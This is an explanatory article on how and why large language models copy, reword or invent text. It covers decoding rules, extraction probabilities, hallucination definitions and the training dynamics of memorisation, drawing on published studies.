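# Why language models sometimes repeat training text, sometimes reword it and sometimes invent

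## How a language model writes, and what counts as copied, reworded or invented

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in small pieces, using statistical relationships learned from an enormous collection of existing writing, called its training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Most of their output is new wording, but some repeats a passage of the training text word for word, some rewords a passage, and some consists of confident statements with no basis. Copying has become a legal problem. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Invention is a more everyday problem, since a false statement from a chatbot usually reads just like a true one.

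Suppose a user types the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four Privet Drive, were proud to say", and leaves the model to carry on. The user's text is the prompt. Here are four ways the sentence might continue:

- an exact quotation: "that they were perfectly normal, thank you very much."
- a light edit: "that they were completely normal, thank you very much."
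- a paraphrase: "there was nothing odd about their household, and they resented any hint that there might be."
- an invention: "that their nephew had won a scholarship to a music school in Vienna."

According to the Stanford AI Lab, most models of even modest size, around seven billion adjustable numbers, have memorised the exact quotation. The other three are illustrations. All four read smoothly, and a model would produce any of them by the same procedure.

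### One token at a time

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Lemley and Cooper prompted a model with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which stops partway through the surname, and the model completed the name and then the sentence. A model's context at any moment is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far.

The model uses the context to compute a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate decoding rule then picks one token, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. That token joins the context, and the calculation repeats. The model stays the same between runs, so when the same prompt gives two different answers, the difference normally comes from decoding.

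The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are set during training. The first and largest stage, pre-training, goes through a huge body of text. At each position, it compares the model's distribution with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It minimises the average penalty, −log p(actual next token | context). When "thank" is the next token after "perfectly normal,", the penalty is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if the model gave it 90%.

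The penalty in that formula falls when the probability rises, whether because the weights now capture something general about English or because they capture something specific to this sentence. The formula also has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text changes the weights in the same way as a true one.

Pre-training alone produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, a later stage that uses example answers, human preferences or other rewards, turns the completion model into an assistant that replies to questions. The standard way to look for copied text is the prefix test, in which a researcher supplies the start of a training passage and checks whether the model produces the rest. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that this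 test suits completion models better than chatbots, and they study only completion models. Much of what researchers know about copying therefore comes from models that most people never use directly.

Saying that a model "chooses" to quote or to invent is shorthand. The procedure above produces one token at a time, and no step in it selects between quoting and inventing.

Lemley and Cooper ran the same procedure on the openings of two novels using Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released for anyone to download. Both novels were in its training data. Given a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. With Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, it continued in fluent, hard-boiled prose that isn't in the novel. The wording was new, but it included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, Sandman Slim, which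 are in the novel but weren't in the prompt.

Nobody designed a switch that makes a model recite training text, but researchers have searched the network for components that might act as one. So far they have no simple answer. The Stanford AI Lab researchers concluded that word-for-word recall is intertwined with a model's general ability to handle language. Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build these models typically can't say where in the weights a particular piece of information is stored.

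### How close is close?

Verbatim text matches a training passage token for token over a stated length. The length must be stated because short matches can easily occur by chance. Anybody might write "Thank you very much", so that phrase alone would not show that a model had copied from Harry Potter. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues prompt the model with 50 tokens and require it to reproduce the next 50 exactly, which has become a standard length. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, mostly use 25 tokens for each part. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated their test on a small open model and found many exact completions, especially of software licences and other boilerplate.

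Near-verbatim text differs from a training passage by a small number of edits. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Swapping "perfectly" for "completely" gives a distance of one when counting in words. Researchers more often count in tokens, and they set a limit in advance, such as five edits in a 50-token passage.

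Exact matching can miss near-verbatim copying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave an older Llama model a prefix from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probability of three continuations. Fitzgerald's exact text had a probability of 14.3%, a slightly altered version had 14.8%, and another had 6.7%. If the model always picks the most probable token, it outputs the 14.8% version, which an exact-match test would not count as copied. The three probabilities add up to nearly 36%, so with random sampling the model would produce Fitzgerald's passage, or something very close to it, more than a third of the time.

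Near-copies can also be long. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reproduces an example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which GPT-4's output followed an article about taxi medallions for several paragraphs. The output has "yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "signature yellow cabs", and "key initiatives" where it had "priorities". It also omits two sentences, one about Mayor Bill de Blasio continuing his predecessors' policies and one about the more than $855 million the city made. Edit distance counts these changes as deletions and substitutions but doesn't measure how they affect the meaning. For example, adding "not" before "perfectly normal" negates the phrase, but the edit distance is still only one.

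Edit distance doesn't work for paraphrase, which carries the content of a training passage in substantially different words. The Dursley paraphrase above shares hardly any words with the original, and by edit distance it's about as far away as the music school in Vienna. To tell them apart, a person or another program has to judge what the sentences mean, and there is no agreed numerical cutoff.

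Novel text matches no training passage in either wording or specific content, though it still draws on what the model learned in training. Cooper and Grimmelmann give an example in which a user asked an image generator for pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognisable, but the pictures are not close copies of any training image, since no such scene existed. The generator combined features it had learned separately. Text models do this constantly, and a long answer can easily move between quotation, paraphrase and new text. Even a single paragraph can be a borderline case, as the *Sandman Slim* continuation is.

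### Truth is a separate question

How closely an output matches the training text doesn't determine whether it's true. The web is full of errors, and a model that copies one exactly misinforms its user. A model can also write a correct sentence that nobody has written before.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, includes an example of text that is both new and false. A user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model praises its unique collections. The alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which Cooper and Grimmelmann say researchers have extracted from ChatGPT, is both copied and true.

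| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbatim** | The alphabetical list of the fifty US states | "We only use ten percent of our brains", a misconception that many web pages repeat |
| **Novel** | "Nineteen boxes of 23 candles hold 437 candles" | A description of the collections at Storyhouse |

Fiction is hard to place in the table because a made-up detail in a story, such as the nephew's scholarship, is false only if the model presents it as what J. K. Rowling wrote.

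Invented content, or hallucination, is a plausible, specific claim that is false or has no support in the model's training text or context. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the word. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), an influential early definition was meant for specific text-generation tasks and assumed a single input text to check the output against. An open question to a chatbot has no such text, and some researchers began to check answers against real-world facts instead.

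Bang and colleagues think that was a mistake. They would call an output a hallucination only if it's inconsistent with the training data or the context, and would treat factual accuracy separately. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo in 2021. That answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the model's training data, so by their definition it isn't a hallucination.

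Their main argument is that the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it lacks information will stop describing Storyhouse, but it needs newer documents to improve its knowledge of the Olympics. The narrow definition is hard to apply because it requires knowledge of the training data, which few developers publish in full. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and about things that don't exist and so can't be in any model's training data. Under either definition, a copied falsehood differs from an invention like Storyhouse because it has a source in the training text.

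### In the weights, in the output, or in the prompt

A model can contain a passage of its training text without ever writing it out. Cooper and Grimmelmann call a piece of training text memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the weights. They call it regurgitation when such a copy appears in an output, and also extraction if the user was deliberately trying to get the copy out.

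A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage led it to give the passage an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare the model's probabilities for what comes next to a loaded die that comes up three 95% of the time. Other continuations are still possible, but one is far more likely.

A failed prefix test is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent from the model's weights, because a different prompt might have produced it. In a commercial product, a filter may also block the copy before it reaches the user, without changing the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from people who search them.

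Not everyone accepts that an output reveals something about the weights. When the *Times* sued, OpenAI suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that with sufficiently precise instructions one could read a *Times* article off a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer with an imaginary program that only repeats its prompt. It can output any article without having memorised it, because all the information is in the prompt. The *Times*'s prompts contained only the beginning of an article, so the rest must have come from the weights. This seems right to the extent that the continuation is too long and specific for a model to produce through general fluency.

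Real models can behave much like the imaginary program. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot version of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to repeat passages given in the prompt. The model reproduced 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere at the same rate. It could copy text from the prompt without having memorised it, so a high score on the training passages alone would have been mistaken for memorisation.

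Assistants with a search function often copy in this way. The software fetches web pages and places them in the context for the model to use. An exact quotation in the answer may come from a page that went online that morning, long after training ended. If the page is older and was also in the training data, you can't tell from the quotation alone whether it came from the context or the weights.

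The two sources can also conflict. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document in the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. That is the better result for a user who wanted to know when Google was founded, but an error for one who wanted a summary of the document.

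## From token probabilities to a whole passage

A next-token distribution covers a single token, but copying a passage requires dozens of matching tokens in a row. The chance of an exact copy depends on the probability the model's weights give each of those tokens and on the decoding rule chosen by whoever runs the model. For some passages, changing only the decoding rule can reduce that chance from more than 50% to almost zero.

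### Picking one token

At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For a token v with score s(v), it is:

p(v) = exp(s(v) / T) / Σ exp(s(u) / T)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the distribution the model learned in training. A lower temperature gives the most probable tokens a larger share, and a higher one spreads the probability more evenly. Temperature raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. A token that is nine times as probable as another at T = 1 is 81 times as probable at T = 0.5, but only about 4.3 times as probable at T = 1.5.

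A decoding rule then picks the token. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) describes the common rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and random sampling draws from the whole distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches p, so the number it keeps varies.

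Suppose only four tokens could follow "The dog barked at the". The first row of the table gives their made-up probabilities, and the other rows show what each rule does to them.

| Decoding rule | cat | postman | door | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Random sampling, temperature 0.5 | 83% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Random sampling, temperature 1.5 | 49% | 27% | 15% | 9% |
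| Top-k, k = 2 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rules can be combined, for example by lowering the temperature and then applying a top-p cutoff. None of them moves a token up the ranking, so "cat" is the most likely choice in every row, and no setting can make "moon" more probable than "door".

### Fifty tokens in a row

The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, each one calculated on the assumption that all the earlier tokens matched:

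p(passage | prefix) = p(token 1 | prefix) × p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × p(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

Researchers can find this number without generating any text. They run the passage through the model once and read off the probability of each token that actually comes next. This is nearly the same calculation as in pre-training. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the penalties for the 50 tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the passage's probability.

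A model can give the right token a high probability at every step and still rarely reproduce a passage exactly. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the chance of an exact copy is about 61%. At 0.95 per token it's about 8%, and at 0.90 it's about 0.5%, or roughly one in 200 attempts.

Temperature greatly affects these numbers. Suppose there are just two candidates at every step, the token from the training passage and one rival. The table gives the chance of an exact 50-token copy.

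| Probability of the training token at temperature 1 | Copy at temperature 0.5 | Copy at temperature 1 | Copy at temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 61% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 54% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The weights are the same across each row. In the bottom row, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of a copy from slightly better than even to about one in 33,000. In the top row, the chance falls by a much smaller factor because the training token starts out favored 99 to one.

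Real passages are less regular, with some tokens almost certain and others doubtful. In their near-verbatim study that used *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extractable if the model has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it, a threshold from their earlier work on books. To reach it, the tokens need an average probability of about 0.87 (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). At most nine of the 50 can have a probability of 0.5 or less, and at most three can have a probability of 0.1 or less. Ordinary prose is hardly ever that predictable for 50 tokens, but because of how training went, some training passages are.

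A passage can have a probability far below this threshold and still show signs of having been in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues took books that Llama 3.1 70B was trained on and paired each with a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. They looked for the 50-token stretch of each newer book to which the model gave the highest probability. These probabilities were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the author. If a 50-token stretch of the older book has a higher probability than any in the newer one, the researchers take that as evidence of memorisation.

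By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. Sampling will never reproduce word for word much of what a model has memorised in this sense.

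### When the likeliest token leads away from the copy

In the table above, a lower temperature always made copying more likely. Greedy decoding, the limit of low temperature, is the best way to get a copy as long as the training token ranks first at every step. If the training token ranks second even once, greedy decoding picks a different token and can't produce the exact passage.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show this happening in Pythia 12B, an open model. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model ranked the correct token first at each of the next 36 positions, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token there, and the text diverged from the original. If the model had produced the correct token at that point, every later token of the original would have ranked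 first. With top-k sampling, it produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest next token, can miss the likeliest passage. Suppose the first token is either A, with a probability of 0.55, or B, with a probability of 0.45. The likeliest continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.95 after B. The passage that starts with A then has a total probability of about 0.28, and the one that starts with B about 0.43. Greedy decoding still produces the passage that starts with A, because A is the likelier first token.

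Sometimes a single wrong token choice changes a fact. Hayes and colleagues prompted the same model with the start of a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Summer Olympics. The greedy output gives the year as 1984, both in the text and in the list of categories at the end, but otherwise matches the article word for word. Top-k sampling produced the exact article text, including the correct year, 9.09% of the time. In another example, the greedy output places a Polish village south-west of a neighbouring one, while the article places it to the east. Both outputs are near-copies by edit distance, but a reader could easily take either for an invention.

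A user who doesn't get the passage at first can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 16.2%, a user would need about six attempts on average. This makes it hard to give one number for how much a model copies. With greedy decoding, the smaller Pythia 2.8B produced exact copies for 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues put the figure at up to 9.04% for top-k sampling with enough attempts. But if a passage counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing across those attempts, sampling needs more than 17 attempts per email to match greedy decoding. So a persistent user could probably extract more than the greedy figure suggests, while most people would probably see less.

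The decoding rule can change which of two models appears to copy more. With greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of attempts. Tiwari and Suh, who tested other models and datasets, found that sampling took between 3 and 81 attempts per passage to overtake greedy decoding, depending on the settings.

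### Adding up the near-copies

Greedy decoding also misses the exact text of the *Gatsby* passage described earlier. Cooper and colleagues used Llama 1 13B with top-k sampling at k = 40, and found that the exact text and two close variants had a combined probability of nearly 36%. They displayed only these three of the many possible continuations.

A passage's near-verbatim probability is the total probability of every continuation within a set edit distance of it, usually five token edits. This total can't be computed exactly because each continuation needs its own calculation and there are far too many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 1.6 million 50-token sequences differ from the original by at most one substitution, and about 1.25 trillion differ by at most two. Insertions and deletions add still more. Almost all of these calculations would be wasted, because they would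 cover changes the model would hardly ever make, such as replacing "the" with "jazz".

An alternative is to sample many continuations from the model and count how many are close to the training text. This works well for common outcomes but takes many samples for rare ones. If near-copies have a total probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Estimating a total probability of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 samples per passage.

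Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search instead, which follows several promising continuations at once:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations.
3. Extend each of those with its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the last token, where all 800 candidates stay in.
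5. Discard the candidates that are more than five edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The result is a lower bound. Every continuation in the sum is a near-copy whose probability is known exactly, so including any that the search missed could only increase the total. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The bound isn't always tight, since the search can drop a near-copy early because of one unlikely token, and it may find nothing at all. But the method suits memorised passages because their tokens rank near the top at almost every step. For one *Gatsby* passage that the researchers also sampled 10,000 times, the bound was about 89% of the estimate from sampling.

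For the Llama 1 passage, the bound is 0.716, so with this sampling rule the model would write Fitzgerald's passage or something within five edits of it in at least seven out of ten attempts. It would reproduce the passage exactly in only one out of seven.

The same pattern appears in larger samples. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. They found that 1.42% were extractable verbatim, or 2.57% when near-copies were included. With greedy decoding, the figures were 0.61% and 1.62%. The rates stayed close to zero on passages from articles written after the model's training data ended, so general fluency can't explain many of these matches. The percentages are shares of the tested passages that pass the one-in-a-thousand threshold, not the share of the model's writing that is copied.

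For some passages, the model can produce a near-copy but not the exact text. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only because of near-copies, and for 1,289 of them the exact text had a probability of zero. Top-k sampling can cause this, because a single token outside the top 40 rules out the whole passage. The differences are often trivial. For one of these passages, a near-copy with a probability of 0.777 differs from the book only in the spacing around the dash in "money—that".

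Near-copies aren't always more likely than exact copies. Tiwari and Suh studied four-token names of people, organisations and places, comparing the probability of the exact name with the total probability of getting exactly one token wrong. With top-k sampling at k = 5, the one-token error was more likely for only about 5% to 7% of names. They explain that a wrong token makes the remaining correct tokens less likely, because the model has to continue from a name that is already wrong. In a long passage of prose, a punctuation error probably affects later tokens much less, and there are more places where an error can occur.

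The decoding rule also matters. With plain random sampling, the near-miss was more likely for at least 36% of the names in one dataset and 52% in the other. A strict cutoff removes many of the unlikely tokens that would turn a name into a near-miss.

### Chance and the shape of the distribution

Whether a model copies a passage or rewords it is therefore partly luck. With the same prompt and settings, it can reproduce Fitzgerald's exact words in the *Gatsby* passage on one attempt and produce a variant on the next.

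Neither luck nor the sampling rule explains why the model gives so much probability to text close to Fitzgerald's. The sampling rule can only sharpen, flatten or cut off the model's distribution. If a model gives each token of an unfamiliar 50-token passage a probability of about 0.3, which would be fairly good for ordinary prose, the chance of writing that exact passage is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, too small for repeated sampling to produce it.

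Sampling several continuations of the same prompt raises the chance that at least one will repeat training text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three open completion models the first 50 tokens of training documents and generated ten continuations of each, with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95. They then searched for matches of at least 50 tokens with any document in the training data. Depending on the model and the data, 9.0% to 13.6% of individual continuations contained a match, but 21.1% to 35.9% of prompts produced at least one match in ten attempts.

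Some prompts lead to copying much more readily than others, and many of those still take a few tries. If the prompt alone decided the outcome, the two sets of figures would be the same, because a prompt would lead to copying every time or never. If every prompt carried the same risk, ten independent attempts would have produced a match for roughly 61% to 77% of prompts. The real figures lie between these two cases. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to chatbots, since post-training may make a model copy more or less often.

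It is less clear why the probability sometimes concentrates on the exact text and sometimes spreads over variants. Among the *Gatsby* passages that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 2, the exact wording made up a smaller share of the near-verbatim probability in larger models. In Pythia models tested on emails, that share rose steeply with model size. The researchers suggest that Llama may have been trained on several editions of the novel, but they leave the causes to future work.

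All these measurements come from models that anyone can download, so researchers can set the decoding rule themselves. Outsiders generally can't see a commercial chatbot's full next-token distribution, and they often don't know the temperature or the cutoffs. Hayes and colleagues note that many commercial models don't use greedy decoding. Someone typing into a chatbot usually can't choose the settings, but the same paper notes that developers who connect to a model through its programming interface often can.

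Lemley and Cooper point out that, besides decoding the model's output, a commercial product's software may alter the prompt before the model receives it and filter the output. Even greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable in practice, because different hardware or numerical precision can shift the probabilities slightly and change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Many deployed models also send different inputs through different parts of the network, and that routing can vary between runs.

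An outsider can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and count how often a quotation comes back exact, altered or not at all. That gives a fair estimate for the product as a whole, on that day and with that prompt. It doesn't separate the effect of the model's weights from that of the settings and software around them.

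## How training fixes some passages word for word

Before training, a language model's weights are random, so it has almost no chance of producing any given 50-token passage word for word. After training, it is more likely than not to reproduce a few passages from its training data, but it still has almost no chance of reproducing most of them. The training procedure is the same for every passage, so the difference must come from the passages themselves, the rest of the training data and the model.

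### One update at a time

Pre-training goes through the data in batches and changes the model's weights after each one. For Pythia, the family of open models that much of this research uses, a batch is 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each. For every token in the batch, the training software calculates which way each weight should move to lower the penalty on that token. It adds these directions together into a gradient and moves all the weights a small step.

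The push on each token's raw score has a simple formula:

push on s(v) = (1 if v is the token that actually came next, otherwise 0) − p(v)

Suppose the model gives "thank" a probability of 1% after "perfectly normal,". The push on the score of "thank" is +0.99, and the pushes on all the other tokens add up to −0.99, with the largest on the most probable ones. Once "thank" reaches 90%, its push is only +0.1. Every token in the passage gets its own push, calculated with the correct earlier tokens as context, so the tokens the model gave the lowest probability get the biggest corrections.

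But the software can't change a score directly. It changes weights that also help to predict everything else, and nearly all of the batch is other text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of one update on a passage's penalty into parts:

change in penalty = effect of the passage's own copies in the batch + effect of the other text + effect of weight decay + effect of momentum

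Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and momentum carries part of the earlier updates forward. The effect of each part of an update on a passage's penalty depends on how sensitive the penalty is to changes in the weights, how far that part moves them, and how well it lines up with the direction that would help the passage. This alignment is a cosine, so it runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the opposite direction). If updates for other text align negatively with a passage, they raise its penalty, and the model gradually forgets it.

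In this made-up example, a passage starts with an average token probability of 0.3 and needs about 0.87 to reach the one-in-a-thousand threshold, so its average penalty has to fall from 1.2 to 0.14. If each encounter lowers the penalty by 0.1 and the training in between adds back 0.01, that takes about 12 encounters. If the encounters are five times as far apart, the training in between adds back 0.05 and it takes about 21. At ten times the distance, the losses cancel the gains and the passage never reaches the threshold. In reality the gains shrink as the tokens become more certain, but spacing matters in the same way.

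### How many copies it takes

Early measurements compared passages that happened to have different numbers of copies in the training data. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Lee and colleagues found that year that removing duplicated text cut word-for-word copying roughly tenfold. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication that summarises both results, adds that near-duplicates count about 0.8 times as much as exact ones.

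Passages with many copies also differ from others in ways that could affect whether a model memorizes them. A software licence, for example, is both common and formulaic. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inserting the text themselves. Starting from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, they continued training Pythia on its original data and added new 256-token passages at chosen intervals. The passages came from web pages newer than anything in Pythia's data. For comparison, they continued training a second copy of the model without the passages.

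After training on a passage once, the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) could reproduce at best about 12 tokens in a row, or about five if the researchers had shuffled the passage's tokens. It reproduced the most 25 to 100 updates later, probably because of the optimiser's momentum. These runs used batches of 128 sequences, and the model reproduced fewer tokens when the batches were larger. Since Pythia's real batches hold 1,024 sequences, Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller could memorise an arbitrary passage after training on it once.

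In other runs the passages came up once every 10,000 or 50,000 training sequences. A model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced longer stretches after 20 encounters than one with 160 million did after 40. The researchers also checked passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised in its ordinary training, and 94% of them came up at least once in every 5 million sequences, or roughly 30 times over all of Pythia's training.

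Later work showed that the effect of repeating a passage depends on how much other text the model trains on. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and other texts between 0 and 256 times each, choosing the number at random. With the same number of copies, the models trained on more text memorised less.

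The outcome also depended on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller dataset, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detectably lower the model's penalty on that passage, but an effect on exact copying appeared only at 16 copies.

When a text appears in training also affects whether the model memorises it. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorised them, but when they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia's developers also expected later text to be memorised more often. They found no such effect at first, but better methods later confirmed it.

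Besides recency, the stage of training matters. Biderman and colleagues also describe research in which models took in new text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, although the models had more unused capacity before that. One possible reason is that a model very early in training doesn't yet handle language well enough to store a sentence efficiently.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

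A model can reproduce some passages exactly without seeing them many times in training, and some without having stored them at all. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models complete exactly, meaning that, given a 32-token prompt, the model produces the next 32 tokens correctly under greedy decoding.

| Type | Rule for sorting | Typical text |
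|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, Bible quotations, web-page boilerplate |
| Reconstruction | A short repeating pattern or a counting sequence | A numbered list of chapters |
| Recollection | Neither of the above | Legal and religious text in unusual versions |

A model can reconstruct a numbered list it has never seen, because the prompt already shows the pattern. Even the smallest Pythia models do this almost as well as the largest. Recitation accounts for most exact copies at every model size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of exact copies in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

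The threshold of six copies comes from the data. When a passage has few copies, a low average penalty is a good sign that the model has memorised it. The penalty is most informative at six copies and much less so beyond that, because the model predicts nearly all heavily duplicated text well, whether or not it can reproduce it exactly.

Some apparent recollection may be recitation or reconstruction. Huang and colleagues read the 6% of memorised passages that fell below their frequency cutoff. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% followed a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases in a way the prompt specified. Sometimes a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on a passage could already produce it.

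Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, think that a passage can leave a lasting trace even if a model is trained on it only once. They followed complex passages, which a compression program could shrink by no more than a fifth, that two open models had been trained on once, early in training. At later checkpoints, some of the models' continuations moved closer to the original again, although the passage hadn't reappeared in training. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring a passage back.

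Their examples don't show that a model can memorise a truly unique passage after training on it once, though the effect may be real. One example is an automated reply in Spanish from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, and another is a website's standard disclaimer. Texts like these probably exist on the web in many slightly different versions. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but a template with a few changed words could pass that filter.

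### The first 1% of training

Eichin and colleagues looked for the moment when memorised passages start to differ from the rest. For each of several Pythia models, they sampled 32 recited passages, with more than five copies each, and 32 recollected passages, with five or fewer. As controls, they sampled another 32 passages in each range of copies that the finished model doesn't reproduce. They left out code and repetitive text.

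In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average penalty on the recited passages diverged from that on the controls after 256 updates, and the penalty on the recollected passages did so after 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1% of Pythia's 143,000 training updates. After 10,000 updates, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost double the share for the controls. Exact copying develops later because it requires every token to be correct.

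The groups differed most clearly in how closely the updates from a passage's own copies aligned with the direction that would most improve the model's prediction of that passage. The match was imperfect because Pythia's training software rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, which turns the update away from that direction. Alignment was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for both control groups. So when the model trained on a copy of a passage it ended up memorising, the update was closer to the best direction for that passage than it was for control passages, even when the memorised passage was rare.

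From update 256 onward, the updates for other text had a steadily more negative alignment with the recited passages, and weight decay also worked against those passages. For recollected passages and controls, the alignment with other text stayed close to zero. This would explain why common passages need so many copies: training on other text keeps weakening the model's memory of them, and each new copy strengthens it again. A recollected passage depends on weight changes that later updates mostly leave alone, so the model can memorize it after a few encounters.

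These alignments come from simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues added their sampled passages to a batch at each checkpoint and calculated what the update would have done. Pythia's developers saved the weights but not the internal state of the training software, so the researchers had to estimate part of that state and leave out momentum. They also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between machines.

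### Larger models and simpler text

Larger models memorise more text and need fewer copies of a passage to memorise it. In the Hubble experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion one on every task at the same number of copies. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reproduced text exactly so rarely that the researchers couldn't reliably compare it with a 3-billion one. A partial explanation from Eichin and colleagues is that other text and weight decay do less to undo memorisation in larger Pythia models.

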